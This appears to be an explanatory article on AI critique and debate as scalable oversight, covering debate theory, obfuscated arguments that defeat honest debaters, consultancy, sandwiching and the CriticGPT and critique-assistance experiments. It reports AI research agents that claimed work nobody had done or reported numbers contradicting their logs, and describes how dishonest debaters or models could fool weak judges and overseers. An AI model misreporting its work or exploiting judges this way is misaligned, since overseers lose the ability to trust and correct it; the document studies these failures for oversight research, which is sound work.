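# Which tasks AI critique and debate can reliably support, from checkable answers to contested questions

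## What critics and debaters do, and how their help is measured

AI critique and AI debate use AI models to help a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decide whether another AI model's answer is right. A critic is a model that receives a task and an answer and writes out what is wrong with the answer. A well-known example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code. In a debate, two models argue against each other. Researchers class both methods as scalable oversight, which means letting a weaker judge supervise a more capable AI system. Evidence on how well they work comes from mathematical theory, experiments with human and model judges, training runs and records of daily use. Most of the experiments use questions with a known answer, and it is much less clear how far their results apply to questions on which people disagree.

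Human evaluators need help because developers train language models partly on their judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Fully checking a program or a page of factual claims takes effort and expertise. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) warn in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that if evaluators skip this check, the model might learn to produce work that looks good to them but is systematically flawed.

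Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who proposed debate for this purpose in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a person can do unaided. A person can label a photograph, so a model can learn to do it by imitation. Few people could steer an oddly controlled robot through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it landed one. In a third kind of task, a person can see the finished answer but can't notice its flaw because it is too subtle. A second model can point out the flaw, but its objection may also be flawed, in which case someone must point that out in turn, and so on. Irving and colleagues arrive at debate by following this chain of objections to its end.

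### A function that fails on an empty list

Suppose a model has written a function that averages a list of numbers by dividing their sum by their count. On an empty list, the function divides by zero and crashes. The judge sees three tidy lines of code and has to say whether the function is correct.

A critic might report that a function crashes on an empty list. The judge can then test the function on an empty list instead of searching for an unknown flaw. The critic might also raise a false alarm, which is a report of a flaw that doesn't exist, such as a claim that the function mishandles negative numbers when it handles them correctly. The judge could discover that error about as quickly.

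In a debate, one model defends the function and the other attacks it. If the attacker brings up the empty list, the defender might answer that the instructions promise at least one number. The judge can then check the instructions, which narrows the dispute from the whole program to one sentence. Irving and colleagues illustrate this narrowing with a choice of holiday. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge follows this single line of argument to a statement they can assess, without hearing every merit of either place. The hope is that two strong debaters will steer towards the line of argument that matters. Experiments usually use a more fixed format. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*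 (2024), for example, gives the two models nearly identical instructions but assigns each its own answer, and the judge reads the transcript after a set number of rounds.

To find out what the opponent adds, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions. A consultant assigned to defend the averaging function would praise its clarity, show it working on five lists and not mention the sixth. Michael and colleagues meant this as a worst case of RLHF, in which a lone non-expert faces an expert they cannot trust. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists consultancy among the set-ups that may induce automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine. Comparison with consultancy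 favours debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that consultancy is probably easy to beat because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself. Whether debate appears to beat consultancy can depend on which version it is compared with. Suppose the adviser picks the right one of two answers 90% of the time. A judge who always accepts the adviser's answer without checking it then scores 90% in open consultancy and 50% in ordinary consultancy. A debate format in which judges score 80% would look worse than the first and much better than the second. Open consultancy is also closer to everyday life. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares a user who must decide whether to accept one model's answer to the judge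 in a consultancy, and a chatbot has normally chosen that answer itself.

Debate also has open variants. In the open debate of Kenton and colleagues, one debater chooses its side and the other must oppose it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, loosen the rules further by letting a critic agree or disagree with a proposer's answer, so that no model has to defend a position it would reject. Another baseline is a judge who gets no help. If debate beats consultancy but not the unaided judge, it has not yet justified the extra effort.

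### Four kinds of task

How much any of this can help depends on what the judge has to go on once the arguing stops.

The averaging function is a checkable task because a program, a proof checker or an agreed key can test the answer. An extreme example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the prime numbers, that the mathematician Levent Alpöge released on 20 November 2026. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Several independent programs had checked the proof, which left human experts to vet the statement of the hypothesis itself. Ordinary code is checked much less thoroughly, since a test suite covers only the inputs that someone thought to include, and people often forget inputs such as the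 empty list.

An ambiguous task comes with a standard, such as a policy or a rubric, that careful people often apply differently. If a platform bans threats and someone writes "you'll regret this" under a neighbour's photograph, two conscientious moderators can disagree about whether the comment breaks the rule. Peer reviewers also disagree about how to apply their standards. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had two separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun of the review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*).

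Whether the measles vaccine causes autism is a contested factual claim. Evidence can settle it, and has shown that the vaccine does not cause autism, yet people hold strong opposing beliefs. The question has a right answer, but the judge's prior beliefs can make it hard to reach. Whether the law should allow assisted dying is a no-consensus question, which means it has more than one defensible answer and informed people remain divided on it. A critic can still correct the facts that either side cites, such as how many people have used an existing law, but if it marks one side's conclusion as a flaw, it is only taking the other side.

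In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks, where progress has been rapid, and on open-ended ones. They point to a study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three co-authored. The study team gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

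The agents in that study had sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the problems that the human graders raised later. Dozens of rounds of this self-review never produced an acceptance, and the agents responded by adding caveats and continuing with the same approach. The papers still failed even though the criticism was often sound, which is a reason not to count a flaw as fixed just because a critic has found it.

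Welleck (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write 15 follow-up papers each on open problems from US national laboratories, and none of the 135 met all the conditions set by the laboratories' scientists. Of these papers, 114 also failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or reported numbers that contradicted the record. This is somewhat encouraging for critics, because many of the failures were checkable, such as numbers that didn't match the logs, even though a paper's overall quality is an open-ended question. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) found that the newest models they tested designed better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly failed to pick better questions. Two papers are a small sample, but they suggest that AI may handle some parts of a research project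 well and others badly.

### Counting the mistakes

When an answer key exists, researchers can measure a critic by counting how many wrong and right answers it flags. For example, if 30 of 100 answers are wrong, a critic might flag 24 of those 30 and 14 of the 70 right ones.

| | Critic flags it | Critic passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Answer is right | 14 | 56 | 70 |

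Recall is the share of wrong answers that the critic flags, here 24 of 30, or 80%. Precision is the share of its flags that fall on wrong answers, here 24 of 38, or 63%. The other 14 flags are false alarms. A wrong acceptance occurs when the judge approves a wrong answer. A judge who always follows this critic will accept the six wrong answers it missed, and one who dismisses some correct flags along with the false alarms will accept more.

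Terminology varies between papers. Elasky and colleagues use "false positive" to mean a wrong acceptance, which they argue is more worrying than a wrong rejection. When the judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, a wrong acceptance teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded, while a wrong rejection only withholds a reward from good work.

The F1 score combines precision and recall into one number, twice their product divided by their sum. For the wrong answers above, it is 2 × 0.63 × 0.80 / (0.63 + 0.80), or about 0.71. The same formula gives an F1 score for the right answers when a pass is treated as the positive verdict. The critic passes 56 of the 70 right answers, a recall of 0.80, and 56 of its 62 passes are right answers, a precision of 0.90, so the F1 is 0.85. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores, here about 0.78.

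Plain accuracy is simpler than macro-F1, but it can be high even for a critic that catches no errors. This critic's accuracy is 80%, and a critic that never flagged anything would still be accurate 70% of the time. That second critic's F1 on the wrong answers would be zero, and its macro-F1 only 0.41. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 because consultancy tends to push judges towards agreeing with whatever the adviser proposes.

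Counting right and wrong verdicts doesn't show how sure the judge was. Michael and colleagues had their judges state a probability and scored them by the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each time they extended the session. A judge who ended at 80% on the right answer after two extensions scored about −0.42. A judge who stayed at 50% and never extended the session scored −1, and one who was 95% sure of the wrong answer scored about −4.3 or lower.

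The count can also credit a critic for luck. The critic that objected to the averaging function because of negative numbers would be counted as a success, since the answer was wrong, even though it objected for the wrong reason. Saunders and colleagues therefore separate whether an answer contains a flaw from whether the written critique points to a real one.

All of these measures require an answer key. Suppose instead that annotators split 70 to 30 on whether each post breaks a policy. A critic that always predicts the majority view will agree with a randomly chosen annotator 70% of the time, and no critic can do better. Two random annotators agree with each other 58% of the time. A worse critic that predicts the majority view on only 90% of the posts will agree with a random annotator 66% of the time (0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3). The critics differ by ten points in how often they predict the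 majority view but by only four in measured agreement, which is too small a difference to detect reliably with a small test set.

Scoring against the majority brings the perfect predictor back up to 100%, but it counts three in ten annotators as wrong on every post. That may be tolerable for an ambiguous policy, particularly if whoever wrote the policy can say what it meant. On a question with no consensus, a high score would show that the critic can predict the majority's answer, but not whether it helps anyone judge better.

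### Whether checking is easier than producing

Critics and debates are useful only if checking work is easier than producing it. Saunders and colleagues' key assumption is that the helper's task is easier to evaluate than the original one, as confirming a reported bug is easier than finding it. Irving and colleagues base their case for debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They motivate this claim with an analogy to complexity theory, but say that whether it holds in a particular setting is an empirical question.

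It is easy to construct cases where the assumption holds. In one of the artificial tasks of Saunders and colleagues, a model must find values that satisfy a long logical formula. The critique names one clause that the values fail to satisfy, and the evaluator needs to check only that clause. But Saunders and colleagues chose these tasks partly because critiques are easier to evaluate there, so the tasks cannot test the assumption.

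Even for the averaging function, a critic can prove the code wrong with one empty list but can't prove it right with any single run. So when a critic finds nothing, the judge has to know how good the critic is at finding errors. In the table, the chance that an answer is wrong falls from 30% to about 10% when the critic finds nothing, but only someone with the answer key could have calculated that.

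A proper test therefore needs judges who cannot do the task and other people who can. Ajeya Cotra proposed such a design in 2021 and called it sandwiching. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) developed it into a research programme in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model using the technique under study, without any input from the experts, including their published writing. Finally, the experts mark the result.

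Cotra gives the example of a language model that has learned from a great deal of both sound and debunked medical research. People with no clinical training must get it to give only appropriate medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical texts. They might ask the same question in many ways and keep only the answers that stay consistent. Once they are satisfied, medical experts look for bad advice the non-experts missed, and the researchers revise the technique and start again. The goal is a technique that works on the first attempt without experts checking the results, because no expert will be able to check a system that outperforms them all.

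In their own first experiment, Bowman and colleagues relaxed the design in two ways. Participants could only talk to the model, not retrain it, and an answer key stood in for the experts. On one of the two tasks, participants counted as non-experts because they had only five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether and let the debaters reveal short quotations. Kenton and colleagues used a weaker model as the judge, and on many of their tasks it had access to everything the debaters had. These disadvantages call for different kinds of help. A procedure that is good at finding the right passage for a judge without the text may be bad at explaining an argument to a judge who has all of it but cannot follow it.

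Using an answer key in place of experts also limits the experiment to tasks with known answers. Sandwiching with real experts can extend to ambiguous tasks, provided the experts agree with one another more than the NeurIPS committees did. It doesn't extend to questions without a consensus, because informed people disagree on the answer and no group of them can serve as the experts.

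## What theory says about the questions debate can settle

In theory, a judge who could never check a whole argument may still be able to check one small piece of it, provided that two opponents pick the piece. Irving and colleagues made this case partly by analogy with Go. A novice can't tell whether a professional's opening move is good, because the reasons for it lie in an enormous tree of possible continuations. But if two strong players play on from that move to the end, the novice can count the score. Their game is only one path through the tree, but it is evidence about the rest because both players chose the best replies they could find.

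In the debate game, one agent's win is the other's loss, and an agent that drops its line of argument loses. In the holiday debate, the agent that proposed Alaska can't answer the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, since that concedes that Bali beats Alaska. This rule would be odd for people trying to learn from each other, but it keeps the debate to one line of argument, which a judge can follow.

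### A disputed sum

Suppose a ledger lists 1,024 payments. One debater, Alice, says they total 500,100, and the other, Bob, says she is wrong. The judge has time to do a few additions but not a thousand.

Alice must now state one total for the first 512 payments and another for the last 512. The judge adds the two, and if they don't come to 500,100, Alice loses at once. If they do but the overall total is false, at least one half's total must be false too. Alice can put the whole error into one half, or overstate one half by 300 and understate the other by 200, but she can't remove it. Bob, who has worked out the true sums, names a half that is wrong, and Alice has to split it into two groups of 256. After ten halvings, the dispute is about one payment. Alice says payment 387 was 190, but the ledger shows 90. The judge has done ten additions and looked up one entry.

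If Alice's total had been right, Bob would have had no false half to name. Whichever half he challenged, she could have split it truthfully, and the halving would have ended at an entry that matched the ledger. Her best strategy is therefore to give the true total at the start. The judge's work grows slowly with the size of the ledger, since a million payments take only twenty halvings.

Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the prime numbers below a huge limit. There are about 10^60 numbers of up to 200 binary digits, but halving the range 200 times narrows the dispute to whether one particular number is prime, which a computer can check quickly. The debaters' job is much harder, because the best counting method the paper cites would take about 10^30 steps, or 40,000 years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

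Debate can narrow a dispute about a long calculation in the same way. Alice states the results after 500,000 steps and after a million, Bob says which half is wrong, and they continue until they disagree about a single step. This works only if the process is deterministic, because two correct runs of a random process could give different results.

### What the theorem assumes

The sum and the primes are examples of a general theorem in complexity theory, the branch of mathematics that sorts problems by how much time and memory they take to solve. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning that its running time grows like a fixed power of the question's length rather than, for example, doubling with every extra digit.

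Such a judge can settle the problems in the class P on its own. If an agent can give it a solution to check, it can also settle problems in NP, such as whether a school can fit its classes into a week without a clash, because a finished timetable is easy to check even if it was very hard to find. If an opponent can reply, the judge can also settle questions of the form "is there a proposal that no objection defeats?", and each further round adds another layer of proposal or objection. If the number of rounds can also grow polynomially, debate reaches every problem in PSPACE. That class contains everything a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on turns. The proof is short because a standard theorem turns every PSPACE problem into a question about who wins a game of alternating moves.

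The result depends on debaters who play perfectly and have unlimited computing power. The question must have a true yes-or-no answer, and the judge must never err. The theorem also lets the mathematician choose a judge that suits the problem, while a real debate has to use the people available.

The judge must also be able to trust the evidence the debaters reveal. Irving and colleagues point out that two agents can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the coin. In the disputed sum, that evidence is the ledger. The paper's one small experiment used the pixels of an image. Two agents argued about which handwritten digit the image showed by revealing real pixels to a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

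Irving and colleagues call the theorem an analogy and don't expect machine learning to solve everything in PSPACE. The analogy leads them to hope that a weak judge need not hold back a strong model.

The assumption of a faultless judge matters because even rare mistakes add up. If the judge of the ledger gets one check in a hundred wrong, about one debate in ten will contain a mistake. Debaters who train to win may also learn to steer towards whatever the judge gets wrong. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Irving describes a similar problem in Go. A program that trains against an opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, but then loses badly to a strong one.

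### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the dispute over the ledger because he knew the true sums. Experiments at OpenAI, which Beth Barnes reported in 2020, showed that an honest debater who knows less can lose. Irving, who had hired Barnes, described them to 80,000 Hours. People debated physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. The team kept changing the rules to block ways for the dishonest side to win, until they found one they couldn't block. A dishonest debater would give a complicated, plausible argument with many parts, containing a mistake that neither debater could locate. When the honest debater said that there must be a flaw somewhere, the dishonest one could reply that anyone who knew of a flaw would be able to point to it.

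AI Safety Fundamentals' *Debate Update*, the experimenters' own account, warns that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, one with a hidden flaw, but it offers no fix. The judge can't just side with whoever complains of a hidden flaw, because a dishonest debater could make the same complaint about a sound argument.

Arithmetic provides a clear example. Suppose the debaters see only the product of two secret 300-digit primes. Both can quickly test that the product isn't prime, but no published method lets ordinary computers find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that no number from 2 up to the square root of the product divides it, which Bob knows is false. She splits the range in two and claims that neither half contains a divisor. Bob has to say which of these two claims is false, and he can only guess. They repeat this with the half he picks. After about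 a thousand guesses, they reach a single number, which almost certainly doesn't divide the product. The judge does the division and decides for Alice, although she never knew where the divisor was either. Bob could have won here by showing the judge the quick test instead, but a hard physics problem may have no such shortcut.

So a lie can be easy to tell and very hard to refute, which is the opposite of what debate needs. Irving says any method in which models help supervise stronger models, not just debate, could have this problem, because a model may be good at producing evidence for a claim and bad at producing evidence against it.

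One response is to limit debate to questions that the honest side can feasibly argue. In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which both the judge and the honest debater need only a feasible amount of computation. Roughly, it covers questions whose full working an honest debater could write out or check step by step. The ledger qualifies because a computer can easily do a thousand additions, but the hidden divisor doesn't. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that this limit left in doubt debate's original promise for highly complex problems.

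Brown-Cohen and colleagues went further in 2025 with prover-estimator debate. One debater, the prover, breaks a claim into parts. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part is to be true, without having to identify which part is false. This avoids obfuscated arguments as long as the breakdown is stable, meaning that small errors in the parts don't overturn the conclusion. Alice's claim about divisors isn't stable, because a single range with a divisor in it makes the whole claim false. Irving adds that the first debater must also know how to answer the claims correctly. Otherwise, a mathematical trick could spread a problem over so many pieces of evidence that it would always count as stable.

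### Arguments with room for error

Li and colleagues published a protocol in October 2026 that makes stability part of the game. In their example, the dispute is about a statistical assumption in a social-science paper Alice has written. Both sides agree that the assumption is justified if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it.

Say there are 99 such papers and Alice claims that 66 of them qualify. If she is wrong that a majority qualify, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims must be false. Bob picks one of the 66 at random and checks it, which gives him at least a one-in-four chance of catching her. After ten tries, the chance is at least 94%.

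Now suppose Alice claims that only 50 of the 99 papers qualify. One bad paper would overturn her conclusion, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, she also loses if he shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural. They argue that if every step of an argument relies on fuzzy human judgement, people should distrust it when one wrong step would change the outcome.

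They measure sensitivity with a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. When two-thirds of the papers supposedly support the claim, ρ is 4, and Bob's chance of picking a false part is at least 1/ρ. If each part has parts of its own, for d levels in total, his chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is at least 1/ρ^d. With three levels of 99 parts each, a full check would cover 970,299 claims. Bob's random route has at least a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one, so about 190 attempts give him a 95% chance.

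The guarantees are also stronger than those of prover-estimator debate, in which training could still leave the debaters dishonest on a small fraction of questions, and the winning reply to a dishonest Alice could depend in complicated ways on how she was lying. In the new protocol, honesty is the best strategy on each individual question, and Bob can follow the same strategy whatever Alice does. All earlier theoretical work on debate treated human judgement as a black box, which a protocol can question but not look inside. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better under this assumption, so further progress will have to come from knowing something about how people reach their verdicts.

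The stability requirement rules out many good arguments. If a proof has a hundred steps and needs all of them, one wrong step invalidates it. In this case ρ is 100, and sampling steps at random is no better than checking every one. This limitation matters little when a proof checker can verify the steps, but it matters more for long chains of reasoning in ordinary language, which no program can check. The protocol is better suited to conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence, none of them decisive.

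### Debaters who have to learn what the judge accepts

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) object that most of this theory is about a game between debaters who already know the judge. Debate is supposed to be a training method, and training may not find a winning strategy even if one exists.

They also doubt that an AI system's advantage over people will be mainly computing power. On a widely held view in computer science, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any physically possible machine. If so, even a superhuman AI is unlikely to solve the worst cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. They suspect that a system such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, appears to solve such problems because it has learned something about the cases that occur in nature. The advantage would then be knowledge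 that people lack, and a theory of debate should explain how models acquire it.

In their own model, Lechner and colleagues assume that the debaters don't know at the start which arguments prove what to the judge. The debaters learn only from the verdicts, one question at a time, and never see the true answers. The researchers construct cases in which opposed debaters can't learn at all, while debaters who cooperate learn after a fixed number of mistakes. Cooperation means that the second debater raises objections in good faith, to lead the judge to the right conclusion.

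A judge's errors do more harm in this model than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after every guess. In online learning, 20 wrong labels lead to about 20 mistakes plus a smaller term. In debate, some problems that would take 10 mistakes to learn from a perfect judge take on the order of 10 × 20, or 200, when 20 of the verdicts are wrong. These problems were specially built and don't show that a typical debate would go this way, but they do rule out a general guarantee that a judge who is right nearly all the time is good enough.

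### Ten uncertain considerations

It is easy to imagine a reliable judge when the last claim in a debate is an entry in a ledger. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, including Irving, consider what happens when it isn't in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They call a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The hard ones are those that people systematically misjudge.

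Their main example is an estimate of how likely a future AI model is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal. Debate would break this estimate into parts, but many would still require judgement. For example, one part might be how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the behaviour of the next real model. Current protocols assume that one person can answer each part correctly, but experts may well disagree about this one. Bowkis and colleagues think that breaking the question up still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they say that how far this is true is an open question.

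Expert agreement isn't enough either. Nineteenth-century physicists widely but mistakenly believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether. An 1880 debate about how light crosses empty space might have narrowed to the claim that every wave needs a medium, and the best-trained judge of the time would probably have accepted it.

The other difficulty is combining the parts. Suppose ten studies each find that a new model is safe, and that each finding is twice as likely if the model is safe as if it isn't. Starting from even odds, ten independent findings raise the odds to 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But if all ten rest on the same theory of how models behave, and would all be right or all be wrong together, they count as only one finding, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.

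Bob may agree with Alice about each of the ten studies and still think her conclusion is far too confident, so he has no false entry to find. The judge of the ledger could combine two halves by adding them, but here combining the parts is the hard step, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that no existing protocol handles it satisfactorily. Bob could turn the shared theory into a separate question, but the judge would then have to decide how likely the theory is to be wrong and how much each study depends on it. Both debaters might also miss other connections. A group of papers can even be connected when no two of them are. For example, the results of two coin flips and whether they match are unrelated in pairs, but any two of these facts determine the third.

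Li and colleagues' protocol, which appeared five months later, doesn't remove this difficulty. Both sides must agree at the start on a simple rule for combining the parts, such as a majority vote, and a person must be able to verify that the rule is right. If 66 papers all rely on the same mistaken method, a majority vote counts the mistake 66 times. Bob's random checks will expose the mistake only if the judge can recognise it from a single paper.

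Disagreements about values raise a different problem, because the theorem needs a right answer. The choice between Alaska and Bali has one in a limited sense, because the traveller is the judge and the best destination is the one they would prefer if they knew the relevant facts. No one person's preferences determine the right law on assisted dying in this way. A perfect debate could show what a particular judge would conclude after hearing the best arguments, but a judge with other values could reach the opposite verdict without making a mistake. The theory does cover whether the measles vaccine causes autism, provided the judge accepts the evidence at the last step.

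Researchers disagree about whether they can solve these problems in time. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight for 90 minutes with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he expected aligning superintelligent AI to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving signalled strong disagreement.

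Irving disagrees even though he told 80,000 Hours that none of the scalable oversight methods in use definitely works at scale, and that obfuscated arguments have no good solution. He believes AI companies already have models grade their own work on fuzzier tasks, and he expects this to work up to a point and then fail. His new organisation, Resolution, plans to look for proofs that particular methods succeed or fail in simplified settings. It hopes to automate much of that work, because a computer can check a proof.

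Experiments could show how often obfuscated arguments arise in practice, but Irving thinks the follow-up experiments run so far have been too underpowered to detect them. He also told 80,000 Hours that when today's models argue back and forth, their accuracy drops sharply after a few turns, while a debate between people can cover dozens or hundreds of points.

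## Experiments in which critics help people check code and summaries

A debate that stops after the first objection needs only a critic and a judge. Saunders and colleagues tested this arrangement with paid evaluators at OpenAI in 2022, two years before CriticGPT. They used summaries that answer a question about a text. One question is about the setting of a story in which a quiet king does all the work himself. The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom, but the narrator reveals in the last line that the king is Steve from the video game Minecraft. The critique is that the summary should mention the video game, which anyone can confirm by reading that line.

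Saunders and colleagues trained a single model to imitate contractors, who wrote summaries, then pointed out flaws in the model's summaries, then marked which of the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. The training data included about 15,000 critiques and 42,000 judgements of helpfulness. Because the same model wrote and criticised the summaries, the critic was no more capable than the writer, and it could also score its own critiques.

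In the main experiment, six contractors worked on each question, and each had to list as many flaws in a summary as they could. Two saw a summary written by the model, two saw an honest one written by a person, and two saw one that a person had written to mislead, with a flaw that was hard to spot. In each pair, one contractor worked alone, while the other saw up to eight critiques, highest-scoring first, and could adopt any of them with a click.

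Contractors given critiques listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. They found at least one flaw in 78% of the model's summaries, up from 54% without critiques, and their average rating of those summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. Most of the extra flaws were minor, usually something the summary left out, but contractors also found more major and critical ones.

People who see eight criticisms might accept more of them, right or wrong. The misleading summaries can test this because their writers had recorded the intended flaw. Contractors found it 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with critiques. The writers also judged the contractors' other criticisms, and considered 73% valid when contractors worked alone and 71% when they had critiques. Since assisted contractors wrote more criticisms, these averages imply that invalid ones also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39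 per summary. That increase is modest given the extra flaws found, but even with help, contractors missed more than half of the intended flaws.

The task was also fairly easy. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) estimates that a person needs only about ten minutes to evaluate a summary. The experiment therefore shows that critiques can make people more thorough at work they could do themselves, which is less than scalable oversight will eventually need.

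### Recognising a flaw and explaining it

A model that can tell that an answer is bad but can't say why is of little use as a critic. Saunders and colleagues therefore compared how well a model produces answers, how well it tells good ones from bad ones, and how well it says what is wrong with them. They put all three on one scale, the quality of the answer that someone would end up with:

- For production, they take a single answer from the model.
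- For recognition, the model writes two answers, and they keep the one it considers less likely to be flawed.
- For critique, the model writes two answers and criticises both. A person, or a program on the artificial tasks, judges the criticisms, and they keep the answer with the less serious valid one.

Suppose a single answer is right 60% of the time, the answer a model picks from two is right 70%, and the answer picked using the model's critiques is right 66%. Recognising bad answers then adds ten percentage points to accuracy, but explaining what is wrong with them adds only six.

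Recognition beat critique on summaries, by about the same margin for small and large models, and also on tasks where the model had to satisfy a long logical formula. Critique did better than recognition on adding six-digit numbers and on multiple-choice reading questions, which Saunders and colleagues attribute to the judge. A critique of a sum names a wrong digit, and the judge is a program that has the correct one, so the model can raise a doubtful objection and the program will reject it if it is wrong.

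The gap on summaries suggests that the models detected problems they didn't report, but there are other explanations. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model may recognise the style of a contractor who tends to write poor summaries, and so correctly predict a flaw without identifying a particular one.

### Bugs inserted on purpose

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues moved from summaries to Python code written by ChatGPT. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, with RLHF instead of imitation, so people had to rate its critiques. This raises the same problem as checking the code directly, because a contractor who can't find the bug in a program may not notice that the critic has missed it too.

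They solved this by having the contractors insert the bugs. One program, for example, was supposed to make a list of *n* separate empty lists. A contractor replaced the correct line with a shorter one that repeated the same list *n* times, so that changing one entry changed them all. The contractor then wrote the comment a reviewer would have left after catching the bug. To keep the bugs subtle, contractors had to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts, although the team didn't strictly enforce this.

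The same contractor then ranked three AI critiques alongside their own comment. They also rated whether each critique mentioned the inserted bug, missed other serious problems, invented a problem or included a nitpick. A reward model learned to predict the overall rankings, and CriticGPT then learned, through reinforcement learning, to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

For comparison, contractors from the same pool reviewed code without help. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, took about 50 minutes per review and could run the code. CriticGPT still caught substantially more of the inserted bugs. Other contractors, who didn't know who had written each critique, preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time.

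Ordinary ChatGPT also caught more inserted bugs than the contractors, so the special training accounts for only part of CriticGPT's lead. McAleese and colleagues estimate that matching the trained critic on inserted bugs without that training would have taken about 30 times as much computing power in the earlier stage of training. They attribute the contractors' poor results mainly to short reviews, and then to unfamiliarity with particular code libraries. They also think some people could surely beat the models. The contractors were the people producing ChatGPT's training data, so the comparison is relevant to RLHF but is weak evidence about how the models compare with expert programmers.

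A second test used natural bugs, which contractors had already found in ordinary ChatGPT answers. Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time, a much smaller lead than in the first test. These bugs were less severe and easier for people to spot, as expected given that a person had already caught them. Neither test included natural bugs that every reviewer had missed, which are the ones people most need a critic to find.

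McAleese and colleagues also trained separate models only to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So a critic can sometimes explain a flaw that a model trained only to recognise flaws has missed, and the gap between recognition and explanation found on summaries is not a general rule.

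### Missed bugs and false alarms

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to mention the real bug, but also to include a false alarm or a nitpick. In one case, a function was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", but it just checked whether the file's path began with that name. CriticGPT correctly flagged that a directory with a similar name would also pass. It also criticized the function for opening files in read-only mode, which was all the function needed.

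McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search procedure. Each of CriticGPT's comments refers to a quoted piece of code. The procedure makes the model start a quotation, samples four continuations, keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and makes each of those start another quotation. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques. It adds a bonus for each quoted passage to the reward model's score and picks the critique with the highest total.

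Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and has two comments, while another scores 0.6 and has four. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the totals are 1.2 and 1.0, so the search picks the shorter critique. With a bonus of 0.3, the totals are 1.6 and 1.8, so it picks the longer one. A larger bonus gives longer critiques that miss fewer bugs but contain more spurious claims. Changing the bonus doesn't require retraining the model. Without the search, CriticGPT was so cautious that its critiques could be less complete than ChatGPT's on natural bugs.

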